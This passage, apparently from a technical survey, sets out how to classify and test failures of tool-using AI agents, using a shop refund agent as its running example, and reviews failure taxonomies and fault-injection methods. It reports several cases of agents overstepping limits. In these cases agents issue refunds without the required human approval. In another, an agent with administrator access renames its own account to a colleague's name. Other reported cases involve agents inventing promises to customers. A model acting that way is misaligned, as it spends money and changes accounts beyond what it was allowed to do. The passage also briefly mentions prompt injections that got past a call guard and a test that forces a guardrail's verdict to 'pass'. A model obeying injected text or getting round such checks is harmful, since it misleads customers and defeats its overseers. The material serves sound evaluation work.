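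The main comparison ran 200 trials on each system. In each trial, either the runtime crashed after an action had taken effect or a request arrived twice. The full configuration never repeated an action, while each of the three simpler ones repeated an action in 117 trials.

Turning off only reconciliation still produced no duplicates. But in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. In the refund example, the key would prevent a second payment, but the agent still could not confirm whether the first was made.

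The label depends on what the agent says next. If it tells the customer that the refund failed when the money has gone out, that is a state failure, even without a duplicate refund. If it says it can't tell whether the refund went through, its belief isn't wrong, so there is no state failure. The run can still break rule 4, because a refund took place and the customer never received a confirmation.

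In a follow-up test with lost or delayed responses, whether a repeated request took effect depended on the target system. The simpler configurations repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never changed a case's status twice, because the target first checked the old status and rejected the second request. A refund tool that refuses to pay more than the order's remaining balance would similarly block a second full refund. Repeated ticket updates can leave the ticket with the same final value, so comparing final values would miss them.

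Xu's counts look more precise than they are because the thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases. The same team built the runtime configurations and the oracle that judged them, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The protection also reduced throughput, with the full configuration completing about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest.

### Multi-step failures

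In another run on order A-1058, the $260 coffee machine that arrived broken, the agent refunds $150, checks eligibility again, and refunds the remaining $110. If the shop's policy check compares the amount of each call with $200, both calls pass. They also fit the schema and follow an eligibility check, and the agent's information about the order is correct throughout. But the refunds total $260, and rule 3 requires a human's approval once the total exceeds $200.

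Whether this is a multi-step failure depends on what data the local checks can access. A policy check that adds the amount already refunded would reject the $110 call, so the run would contain an ordinary policy failure. Some call always crosses a cumulative limit, and a check that can access the running total can assign the failure to that call. The multi-step label therefore has a fixed meaning only if the builder writes down what each local check can access.

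The forgotten confirmation email is a clearer case. Checks on individual calls can't catch it, no matter how much they read, because no call breaks rule 4. The omission becomes a failure only when the run ends.

In both examples the problem shows up late. This also happens when an early fault spreads, but a spreading fault starts with a wrong call that a check could flag, and a multi-step failure has no such call. For example, if the agent opens the wrong order at step 1, it may go on to check, refund and email about that order. All four calls would then be wrong because of the first, which a check comparing the order number with the customer's message would flag.

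### The first failing step

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) locates the first call in a run that could not be carried out. A prefix is the first *k* calls of a run. It is executable if every call in it names an available tool, fits the schema, uses values that exist and are current, meets the tool's stated preconditions, and is accepted by the environment. A program replays the calls in order and stops at the first one that fails, without using a language model as a judge. The first-error depth is the number of that call, or *T* + 1 if all *T* calls work.

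In the run where the agent sends "forty-eight dollars" at step 3, gets a rejection, succeeds at step 4 and emails the customer at step 5, the first-error depth is 3. The calls at steps 4 and 5 work, but any prefix that includes them also includes the rejected call, so no such prefix is executable. The run counts as a success after recovery.

Agents can complete tasks even when some of their calls fail. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calling, Llama-4 Maverick followed unchecked plans and completed 148 tasks (74%). Only 10 of the 200 runs were executable from start to finish, and all 10 succeeded. The other 138 successes came after at least one failed call. When a language model checked the plans first, 88% of runs were fully executable, but the success rate rose only to 79%.

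Plan checking did not consistently help on the 164 airline and retail tasks of Sierra's τ³-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance goes out of date as the customer responds, but they didn't test this explanation.

On τ³-bench, fully executable runs were often still wrong. With GPT-5.4, 95% of the runs of an agent without a separate plan were fully executable, but none of the four agent designs completed more than 51% of the tasks. At least two in five of that agent's runs therefore failed even though every call worked. Not all of these are multi-step failures, because many policy and state failures also pass the executability test. For example, a permissive tool accepts a forbidden refund or a refund on the wrong order.

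### Root causes and propagated errors

First-error depth identifies one call and leaves open whether later errors came from it. Guo and colleagues address this with a graph. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the later step depends on the earlier one. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5, and a step fails if its score is below the threshold for its type. AgentEval then applies this rule to each failing step:

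1. If none of the steps with an arrow leading directly to it failed, the step is a root cause.
2. If at least one of them failed, the error is propagated, and AgentEval attributes it to the one with the lowest score.

The tests used 450 runs from three workflows (customer service, data analysis and document processing), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as the agents. In 63% of the failing steps, the error came from an earlier step. Counting failing steps would therefore greatly overstate the number of separate faults.

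Human experts annotated 150 of the runs. AgentEval identified the same root cause as the experts in 72% of cases, compared with 38% for the same judge without the graph. Two experts agreed with each other in 81% of cases. The judge also found more of the failing steps with the graph, 89% compared with 67% without it. This gain may come from added context rather than the attribution rule, because the graph determines which earlier outputs the judge reads alongside each step.

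To test the attributions, Guo and colleagues took 30 failing runs, replaced the supposed root cause in each with a correct output, and scored the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 of the 30 runs.

The rule follows only one arrow back at a time. If a bad step narrowly passes its threshold, the next failing step is wrongly labeled the root cause. This error accounted for 26% of the wrong attributions. Another 33% involved a true cause three or more steps back, and 41% involved separate failures that met at one step. Searching all earlier steps for the lowest score raised accuracy to 75%, but it also raised false attributions from 6% to 14%. Accuracy was lower on runs from tau-bench, at 61% for retail and 55% for airline.

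For the split refund on the coffee machine, the rule has nothing to trace if each step earns a good score.

### A stale read and a forbidden refund

The definitions differ most when an early read is wrong and the harm comes several steps later. Suppose customer C-77 asks for a full refund on the kettle and $100 for a dented mixer, order A-1072, which cost $250. A colleague already refunded $120 on the mixer this morning. The shop's two read-only tools read from a copy of the database that doesn't yet include that refund.

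| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order`, A-1041 | paid: 48.00, refunded: 0.00 |
| 2 | `get_order`, A-1072 | paid: 250.00, refunded: 0.00 (true value: 120.00) |
| 3 | `check_eligibility`, A-1041 | eligible: true, max_amount: 48.00 |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, A-1041, 48.00 | processed |
| 5 | `check_eligibility`, A-1072 | eligible: true, max_amount: 250.00 |
| 6 | `issue_refund`, A-1072, 100.00 | processed |

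The agent then sends both confirmation emails. Refunds on the mixer now total $220, and no human has approved them.

| Definition | Label |
|---|---|
| Schema | No failure. Every call fits its tool. |
| Policy | Failure at step 6, which breaks rule 3. |
| Dependency | No failure. The order record and the eligibility result both come before the refund. |
| State | Failure at step 6. The call assumes that nobody has refunded the mixer before. |
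| Multi-step | Failure of the whole run if no local check reads the live database. Otherwise no failure, because step 6 fails a local check. |
| First-error depth | No error, because `issue_refund` accepts the call. If the tool enforced rule 3, the depth would be 6. |
| AgentEval's rule | Depends on the judge's scores for steps 2 and 6. |

Small changes to the shop would change these labels. If the policy told the agent to re-read an order right before paying, step 6 would also be a dependency failure, because the history contains no such read. If the policy check used the same outdated copy as the agent, the check would allow the refund.

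Under AgentEval's rule, if the graph has an arrow from step 2 to step 6 and both steps score low, step 2 is the root cause and step 6 is a propagated failure. If only step 6 scores low, step 6 is the root cause. But AgentEval's judge rates a later step by the information that step received, and a $100 refund is reasonable for an order with no earlier refunds. A judge without access to the live database would probably pass both steps and report no failure.

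## What the grades measure and what they leave out

The word "graded" implies that the classes run from less to more of something, but their names leave open what that is. A grade could measure any of these:

- the evidence an observer needs to see the failure;
- how hard the failure is for the agent to avoid;
- how hard it is for a detector to find;
- how much harm it does.

### Four possible orders

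The definitions fit best if the grades measure how much evidence an observer needs to find a failure. An observer can find a schema failure from the call and the tool definitions. For a policy failure, the observer also needs the written rules and the role of the person the agent serves. A dependency failure requires the history as well, a state failure also requires the live environment, and a multi-step failure also requires the rest of the trace.

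This is one way to read the order of the classes, and it has exceptions. The finished trace shows that the confirmation email was forgotten, so detecting a multi-step failure doesn't always require the database access that detecting a state failure does. A policy rule can also depend on a fact that only the database holds, such as a delivery date.

Difficulty for the agent varies with the model and the interface. Iyer's models, for example, invented far fewer tools when the interface enforced the schema. Schema failures can therefore be common in one team's agents and almost absent in another's.

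How hard a failure is to detect depends at least as much on what data the detector can access as on the class of failure. A duplicate refund is easy to find in the payment records, but the trace alone may not reveal it. Checking a policy rule such as "be polite" requires only the text of the conversation, but people still disagree about whether an agent broke it.

Harm depends on what a particular call does, as five refund runs show.

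| Run | Class | Evidence needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the amount as text, gets a rejection and corrects it | Schema | Call and tool definition | None |
| The agent refunds $4,800 for the $48 kettle | Policy | Call, rule 2 and the eligibility result | $4,752 |
| The agent refunds an eligible kettle without the required check | Dependency | Trace up to the refund | None this time |
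| The agent refunds a kettle that a colleague has already refunded | State | Live database | $48 |
| The agent refunds correctly but sends no confirmation email | Multi-step | Finished trace | No money, but an uninformed customer |

The policy failure costs the shop about a hundred times as much as the state failure, and the multi-step failure costs it no money. Different amounts would change the order again. So the claim "our detector handles the higher grades" means little unless the builder states which of the four measures the grades refer to.

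### A close match from enforcement

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks bad calls and sorts them in nearly the same way. The system sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. Each check uses a snapshot of the database and a log of earlier events, and the system runs the call only if the policy allows it.

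The test used 278 tau2-bench tasks and five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model ran every task once without the guard, once with a guard that only refused blocked calls, and once with a guard that also gave an explanation. Sankar and colleagues also replayed the unguarded runs through the guard's rules to see which calls it would have blocked.

| LeanGuard category | Nearest class | Rule-breaking calls, no guard | Of these, changed data | Calls blocked, with guard |
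|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | Schema | 312 | 0 | 551 |
| State incompatibility | State | 36 | 14 | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | Dependency | 187 | 17 | 411 |
| Authorization failure | Policy or dependency | 13 | 0 | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | Policy | 40 | 3 | 313 |

The unguarded counts are another case of the orders disagreeing. Invalid invocations were the most frequent violation, but none of them changed any data. State incompatibilities were rare, and 14 of the 36 went through. (The 13 authorization failures are a lower bound, because the replay could not check whether the customer had consented.)

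LeanGuard's categories don't exactly match the six classes. Of the 572 blocked authorization failures, 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed. The definitions used here would class these as dependency failures, because an earlier step, the confirmation, is missing from the history. LeanGuard also has no multi-step category, because it checks one call at a time. It can use the history, for example to allow only one modification per order, but it can't flag an email that the agent never sends.

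Its list also puts state before history, which suits a guard that has a fresh database snapshot at every call. Someone working from exported traces has the history first and may never see the database, so the order of evidence depends partly on who is observing.

Nearly all of the 551 invalid invocations came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own phone, and only 17 had malformed arguments. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 164 of the blocked temporal calls. Agents also retried, so the 1,702 blocked calls in the guarded runs (including 72 technical faults) came from 1,146 distinct actions. The guard detects only what its 45 rules describe, and the counts cover only fairly small models from one family.

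LeanGuard's remaining failures also show that a taxonomy of calls leaves out harm done through the agent's text. In a separate prompt-injection test, where an attacker plants instructions for the agent, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard. The guard had let no call through in 158 of them, and only calls that read data in the other 131. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a misreported bill or a false statement about policy.

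### One label or several

Sankar and colleagues use a multi-label scheme, counting a blocked call in every category whose rules it breaks, so the five categories contain 2,004 labels for 1,630 blocked calls. A single-label scheme gives each case one class, which makes the cases easier to count but requires a rule for choosing a class when more than one applies.

One such rule is to use the first observable layer at which the run departs from its contract. The contract is everything required of the run, including the tool definitions, the written rules and the task. A builder applies the rule as follows:

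1. Compare each call with the tool definitions. A mismatch is a schema failure.
2. Add the written rules and the person's role. A forbidden call is a policy failure.
3. Add the history. A missing step or value is a dependency failure.
4. Add the live environment. A conflict with it is a state failure.
5. If no call departs from the contract, compare the finished run with it. A departure here is a multi-step failure.
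6. If nothing departs, the run is a happy-path case.

The label can depend on whether "first" means the lowest layer or the earliest step. Suppose an agent looks up a made-up order number at step 1 and sends an amount as text at step 3. The lowest layer that fails is schema, but the earliest failure is the dependency failure at step 1. A builder who cares about where a failure starts can find the earliest faulty call, then label it by the lowest layer that fails in that call.

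The label also depends on how much the policy check at step 2 can read. If it can read only the call, the rules and the role, a skipped eligibility check is classed as a dependency failure. If it can also read the history, the same omission is a policy failure, because rule 2 requires the check. The dependency class then covers only prerequisites that no written rule mentions, such as a source for an order number. The narrower policy check has trouble with the $4,800 refund, which exceeds a cap that appears only in the history. No label before step 3 fits, yet nothing is missing from the history. The simplest solution is to let the policy check read any value that a rule names, except where the rule is about the order of steps.

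The stale-read refund from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. At step 6 of that run, the agent refunded $100 for the dented mixer without the approval that rule 3 requires, because it had read an outdated copy of the database that was missing an earlier $120 refund.

| Labeling scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| Several labels | Policy and state, both at step 6, plus multi-step if the shop's own checks can't read the live database |
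| One label, narrow policy check | State, because only the live database shows the departure |
| One label, policy check that looks up every value a rule names | Policy, because the check finds the earlier $120 |
| One label, trace only | Happy path |

The last row is the dangerous one, because it puts a forbidden payment among the clean controls.

Published taxonomies use other precedence rules. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, label the point where the defect entered if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the first visible sign. For the mixer, that is the outdated read at step 2, four steps before the payment. They also record what was responsible, and a tool that returns old data would probably count as an external cause. Depending on the taxonomy, the same run's failure can be placed at step 2 or step 6, and the agent may or may not be held responsible.

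### Taxonomies built from observed failures

The six classes come from asking what a call or a run can violate. Several research groups instead derived their categories from failed runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best known result, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which is based on systems in which several LLM agents work together.

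Their annotators read more than 150 traces from five such systems, wrote down each problem they saw and grouped the notes. Three of them then labeled traces independently to test the draft. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the first round, on five traces, kappa was 0.24. The annotators then redefined, split, merged and dropped categories until it reached 0.88, in a study that covered 15 traces. An LLM judge (OpenAI's o1) later agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77.

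The result has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **specification:** disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, step repetition, loss of conversation history, and being unaware of termination conditions;
- **misalignment between agents:** conversation reset, failing to ask for clarification, task derailment, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and a mismatch between reasoning and action;
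- **verification:** premature termination, missing or incomplete verification, and incorrect verification.

The April 2025 version of the paper gives two different sets of percentages for these groups. Verification accounts for 21% of failures in one diagram and 31% in another, so the frequencies are less settled than the categories. The data set has since grown to 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

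MAST defines a failure as not achieving the task's objective, so the kettle refund without an eligibility check wouldn't count. A MAST label doesn't by itself show that a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and, with Gemini-3-Flash, found step repetition in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification separated the two groups better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

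*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses nine failure categories and gives each run one label. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, then chose the critical one, the earliest from which the agent never recovered. Three annotators independently labeled 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89. That figure isn't directly comparable with MAST's 0.88, because MAST annotators decide whether each of 14 modes occurs in a trace, while AgentRx annotators choose a single category. Annotating 170 failed runs took 62.5 hours.

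Only one of those 170 runs had an invalid tool call as its critical failure. That count doesn't measure how often agents make invalid calls, because a rejected call produces an error message and the agent can often recover. When it does, AgentRx assigns the run to whatever went wrong later.

The 39 failed retail runs from the original tau-bench, all by GPT-4o, are the closest to the refund agent. Their critical failures were as follows.

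| AgentRx category | Share of failed retail runs | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent | 33.3% | None |
| Not following the instructions or plan | 20.5% | Policy, dependency or multi-step |
| Misinterpreting a tool's output | 20.5% | State, if a later call relies on it |
| Misreading the user's goal | 15.4% | None |
| Request that no tool supports | 5.1% | None |
| Inventing information | 2.6% | Dependency, if the invention enters a call |
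| System failure | 2.6% | None, because the agent is not at fault |

The ninth category, a safety block, did not occur in these runs, and neither did invalid invocation. The three categories about what the user wanted make up 21 of the 39 failures, so on this mapping, more than half of the retail failures began with something the six classes don't describe. The sample is small and the model is old, so the exact share matters less than the kind of failure.

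### Faults in the software around the agent

Two larger studies examine software projects rather than traces. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 agent projects on GitHub. They examined a sample of 385 and derived 34 fault types under four headings: reasoning and control (86), context and memory (67), tools and integration (62), and infrastructure (155). These printed counts total 370.

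Most of these are faults in the code that runs an agent. Problems with installing and maintaining software packages account for 72, and tool invocation for only 11. Such a fault may never affect a refund, or it could lead to several classes of failure. For example, a change to the payment service's interface could cause a rejected call one day and a timeout followed by a duplicate refund the next. Shah and colleagues' types therefore describe causes that a builder might plant, while the six classes describe the resulting failures.

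A survey of 145 practitioners gave the 34 types an average relevance of 3.97 out of 5, and 122 respondents said that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. A high relevance rating doesn't show that two people would sort the same bug alike. The comments on what was missing are more useful for a refund agent. Respondents named:

- outputs with a valid format but the wrong meaning;
- breakdowns in coordination between agents;
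- workflows that get stuck waiting for a human's approval;
- agents that keep calling tools after finishing the task;
- traces too thin to debug from.

A schema check can't detect wrong content in output that has the right format. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting structured output from a model on five business tasks. Three of them produced almost only schema-valid output, but their average scores for correct content were 0.91 to 0.94.

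Li and colleagues combined 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub. Their taxonomy has 65 failure types. It also records the stage of work, the capability involved (such as reasoning or carrying out actions), and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. A failed tool call can result from a wrong argument by the agent or from a service outage, and this last field separates the two.

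The types of failure recorded depend heavily on the source. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes and 2.8% of the literature records, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues warn against using either set to estimate how often agents fail in practice, since developers report bugs they can see and researchers write about problems that interest them.

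They also tested coverage. About two-thirds of the records in each source had a type with no counterpart in MAST, while every MAST mode matched at least one of their types. When they looked more closely at 50 episodes, they found 39 that MAST couldn't express, but these judgments agreed with the type-level mapping on only 36 of the 50. After finalizing the taxonomy, they coded 69 failures from 12 later studies, and 68 fitted. That is a good result, but the test was easier than it sounds because the 65 types include general ones for cases whose details are unknown.

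### Failures with no class of their own

The observed taxonomies contain at least five kinds of failure that the six classes have no name for.

| Failure | Refund example | In MAST | In AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | The customer wants a replacement kettle, and the agent correctly carries out a refund | Failing to ask for clarification, task derailment | Misread goal, under-specified intent |
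| Fabrication | The agent promises the money within three days, which no tool result or rule supports | No mode of its own | Inventing information |
| Loop | The agent reads the same order 40 times | Step repetition, unaware of termination conditions | No category of its own |
| Early stopping | One lookup times out, and the agent ends the conversation | Premature termination | Not following the instructions or plan |
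| Coordination | One agent finds that an order is ineligible, but the agent that pays never receives the result | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | No category of its own |

Most of these runs could go into the multi-step class, because each call passes its local checks while the run as a whole breaks a requirement. But the class would then combine a forgotten email, a misunderstood customer and an invented promise, which have little in common except that none can be identified from a single call. It would be almost impossible to tell from a detector's result on that class which of these kinds of failure it can find.

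The loop may not be a failure. If the agent ends with the right refund and no rule limits the number of reads, the run meets every requirement, though slowly. A builder who wants to count loops as failures has to write a limit into the contract first.

How the coordination example is classified depends on how many agents the case covers. If the case includes only the trace of the paying agent, that agent has skipped a prerequisite, and the failure fits the dependency class. If the case covers both agents, the check did take place, and the failure is in the handover between them.

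Even MAST doesn't cover every arrangement of agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their data private from each other. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST. MAST's step repetition, lost history and conversation reset also assume a shared process, so they don't apply when each agent keeps its own context.

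### Where errors enter

The six classes mostly assign a failure to the call where it becomes a violation, but the mistake that caused it may have happened much earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The runs came from MAST's data and from Who&When, a collection of failed runs with human labels for the decisive mistake.

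The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. Most faults were wrong decisions or fabrications about the task, its plan or its facts. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault entered before the step that the human labelers had marked as decisive. Both placements may be correct, because the decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved the run, and an agent may pass several points where it could still recover.

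In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or check flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the bad information. This suggests that a detector reading the trace could have found many of these failures early. A detector might still miss them, since an annotator who knows that a run failed has an easier job.

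One instance of Claude annotated each trace, with no second reading, and it rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. The origins are also early partly because an origin is defined as the earliest fault that mattered. A separate text search, which didn't depend on the annotator, covered all 58 Who&When runs of one hand-built system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. None of the six classes, MAST's modes or Who&When's labels covers this failure.

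Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows how far a failure's symptom can be from its origin. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. The rename might be a policy failure, if a rule forbids changes to user accounts. The agent was also wrong about who received its message, which is a state failure. Neither label identifies the original mistake, which was the decision to rename an account instead of searching for Alex Turner's.

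It is therefore safer for a known-failure set to store the origin and the first violation as separate fields (steps 2 and 6 in the mixer case). If the set stored only step 6, a detector that flagged the outdated read at step 2 would appear to be wrong even though it had found the cause.

### Six rules or sixty-five types

With a small, rule-based taxonomy, a builder can create a failed run and know its correct label in advance. A builder who removes the eligibility check from a clean run knows which requirement the new run breaks, because the definition refers to the run's history and the check is no longer there. "Task derailment" has no such rule, so someone would have to judge whether the agent had lost track of the task, and that judgment is hard to make consistently. Agreement between annotators on the first MAST draft was a kappa of 0.24, and after calibration Li and colleagues' two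 human annotators reached 0.65 on the failure types in the GitHub data.

Each rule-based class also corresponds to a kind of access the detector needs. If a detector misses every state failure, the first thing to check is whether it had access to the database. There is no similarly obvious first check for a low score on "inventing information".

The case for an empirical taxonomy is that a test set can follow its six definitions perfectly and still miss what usually goes wrong. In the retail runs behind AgentRx, more than half of the critical failures concerned the user's intent, and none was an invalid call. If a builder planted equal numbers of failures in the five failing classes, a fifth of the set would be schema failures, and no case would test whether the agent misunderstood the customer.

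But observed frequencies are also a poor basis for choosing proportions. They vary between GitHub and research papers, between systems, and with the rule for picking the critical step. Finding rare types also takes a lot of data. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) resampled its 3,211 failed runs and found that 50 runs recovered all 17 broad categories but only 81% of the 26 detailed types. Recovering 99% of the detailed types took 2,000 runs. A small team can collect 50 failures, so it can find out which broad kinds its own agent produces, but not how common the unusual ones are.

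The evidence favors using both approaches. The six classes can supply the labels, and a sample of the agent's own failures can show what those labels miss. For the refund agent, the first cases to add would be an ambiguous customer request and a promise the agent invents. Each would need a written requirement, such as "ask before choosing between a refund and a replacement" or "state a payment date only if a tool has returned one". Under the second rule, the three-day promise is a violation, so a builder can plant and label it without having to infer the agent's reasoning.

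## Building cases whose failures are known

A written requirement defines what counts as a failure. The builder still has to produce a run that violates that requirement at a known point, and to show that nothing else in the run went wrong.

A builder can put a failure directly into a test case or introduce a fault that may cause one. If the builder deletes the eligibility check from a recorded refund run, the failure label is certain immediately. An agent might still respond correctly when `check_eligibility` times out, so labeling that case a failure is only a prediction until someone inspects the agent's response.

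### The procedure

1. Choose a task whose result the oracle can check.
2. Record a run in which the agent does everything required, and verify it with the oracle. This run is the clean twin.
3. Choose a failure class and a site, such as the call at step 3.
4. Plant one fault there and change nothing else.
5. Confirm that the fault took effect.
6. Confirm with the oracle that the run now contains a failure of the intended class.
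7. Take the fault out, run the case again, and confirm that it succeeds.
8. Store the label, the site and the clean twin with the case.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, followed much of this procedure on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps. They planted four everyday hazards: a message in which someone other than the user asks to change the task, an instruction hidden in a record, a request that requires an app outside the task, and an error that doesn't reveal whether a payment or other change went through. They left out 37 of AppWorld's 244 scenarios because these only read data, which gave the evaluator no change to check, and one more because it failed a validity check. The remaining 206 scenarios, with three versions each, gave 618 tasks.

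A single successful clean run (step 2) is weak evidence when an agent's behavior varies. The 16 models in Lia and Dipta's study passed only 69.5% of the clean twins on average. If an agent fails three in ten clean runs, a similar share of its faulted runs would have failed even without the fault. Repeating the clean run several times shows this background failure rate. Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it picks its most likely output, reduces the variation.

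Planting one fault at a time (step 4) keeps the cause identifiable. When Lia and Dipta planted all four hazards in the same task, 18.9% of the failures they flagged appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, and 21.1% appeared in more than one. They therefore couldn't attribute about two in five of these failures to a single hazard.

A fault can also be present in the environment without ever reaching the agent, which is why step 5 is separate. In the runs with all four hazards, the hidden instruction reached the agent 56% of the time, and the message asking for a change reached it 77% of the time. A run in which the agent never opened the message provides no evidence of how it handles such messages.

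The record stored in step 8 needs the versions of the tool definitions and the policy, as well as separate sites for the fault and the first violation.

### Four ways to plant a fault

| Method | Realism | Cost | Certainty of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or program writes the whole trace | Low, because no agent acted | Low once the templates exist | High for the planted defect; its consequences are also invented |
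| A builder edits a recorded trace | Medium; the wording is real, but the agent never reacts to the edit | Low | High if the edit leaves no contradictions |
| An interceptor changes what passes between a live agent and its tools | High for tool and service faults | A working system and a new run for every case | High for the fault; the failure needs an oracle |
| A language model corrupts an agent's steps during a run | Varies with the model's inventions | Many model calls, but little human labor | Lower, because the model may not make the error it was told to make |

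### Authored and edited traces

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) used templates to generate 550 failure scenarios in ten domains, including customer service and financial trading. The generator starts with a correct trace of 8 to 15 actions by several agents. It picks a step and a type of bug, such as a logic error or a skipped validation, writes the bug into that step, and changes later steps to show the consequences. Wang then checked that removing the bug prevented the final error and that the bug's effects reached the step where the error appeared.

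Those checks show that each scenario is internally consistent. Because the generator also wrote the steps after the error, the checks can't show that a real agent would have carried the error forward.

Templates can also make the location of the bug predictable. The generator put 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3 and only 10% at step 7 or later. Wang's detector, a scoring formula that uses no language model, ranked the right step first in 94.9% of scenarios, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 with the full trace. With only features of a step's position, such as its distance from the error, the formula still reached 87.3%, so a detector can do well on this set without using what the agents wrote.

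Wang argues that this is more than an artefact of the benchmark, because early decisions shape everything that follows in deployed systems. The traced runs in the previous section did show that natural failures tend to begin early, but that tendency is much weaker than a pattern that reveals the exact step almost nine times in ten.

Editing a recorded trace keeps the wording and detours of a real agent, but the edit must be consistent with the rest of the run. If a builder deletes step 2 of the kettle run and the agent later writes, "I've confirmed that your order is eligible," the case contains a false statement as well as a skipped check, and a detector might flag it for the wrong reason. A call without its result or a gap in the step numbers would also reveal the edit.

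The later steps also come from a run in which nothing was wrong. This is harmless for mistakes an agent wouldn't notice, such as a forgotten email, but unrealistic for a rejected call, because a real agent would have seen the error message and responded to it.

### Interceptors between agent and tool

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant. They used interceptors, which are software that can delay, replace or redirect what passes between an agent and its tools. The faults included unavailable tools, corrupted results, forced loops and tasks sent to the wrong agent. Five inputs per application gave 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, so every faulty run can be compared with a clean run on the same input. All the agents used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B,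 at temperature 0.

The interceptors recorded the type and location of each fault separately, and the team removed all markers of the injection from the traces. An automated audit then compared each faulty run with its twin to check for an expected sign of the fault. For example, a forced loop had to contain at least three identical calls, and an oversized output had to be more than 1.3 times as large as the clean one. When a case lacked its sign, Zhang and colleagues repaired the injection rather than drop the case, because dropping such cases would bias the set toward easy ones.

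This audit confirms that a fault occurred, not that it caused a failure. A tool that responds 15 seconds late counts as a labeled case even if the application still produces the right result. Even the fault was sometimes hard to see, because the receiving agent's own work took a variable amount of time. When the interceptor delayed a message between two agents by 15 seconds, the measured difference from the clean twin ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

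The cases with a bypassed guardrail have a more serious problem. A guardrail is a check that blocks forbidden requests, and the interceptor changes its verdict to "pass". The audit is supposed to confirm that the request breaks the policy. But Zhang and colleagues explain the detectors' misses by noting that the guardrail also passes a harmless request in the clean twin. If the request is harmless, the injection changes nothing, so a detector that reports a normal run is arguably right. None of the five detectors listed the bypass among its top three guesses for more than one of the 25 cases. Across all faulty runs, the best detector, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault type first 24.8% of the time.

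*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines interception with recording. The tool runs an agent normally and saves every tool response. It then changes exactly one of the saved responses and runs the agent again, returning the saved response whenever the agent makes the same call. If the agent takes a different path, its new calls go to the real tools. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same saved responses, every scenario had the same pass or fail result, so differences between clean and faulted runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

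The same setup can test whether a repair works on an identical fault. Adding automatic retries to an agent using Llama, the weakest of the five tested, raised its success rate after timeouts from 30% to 100%. None of the repairs helped much with stale data, where a tool returns an outdated value without an error.

### A language model that corrupts steps

*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the errors. It starts with tasks that a multi-agent system solved at temperature 0. For each new run, an injection plan assigns one or more agents errors from MAST's 14 failure modes. When one of those agents takes its turn, the language model either alters the agent's input or replaces its output with a faulty one. It might write an endless loop in a programming task, or a plausible but wrong calculation in a math task.

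Kong and colleagues inject errors into agent runs, keep only the runs that fail, and use the injection plan to label each one. This produced 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and six benchmarks. By comparison, the hand-labeled Who&When dataset has 184 errors.

If the original run succeeded and the altered one failed, that is good evidence that the intervention caused the failure, but it doesn't establish which kind of error occurred. For example, if the plan calls for an agent to withhold information but the model writes a wrong number instead, the failed run still enters the set labeled as withheld information. If the model altered only what the agent received, the agent may also have ignored the change and made some other mistake. A builder who uses this method should therefore have people compare a sample of the runs with their plans.

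Models trained on the Aegis runs also became better at attributing the natural failures in Who&When, which is some evidence that the planted errors resemble natural ones.

### Faults that never become failures

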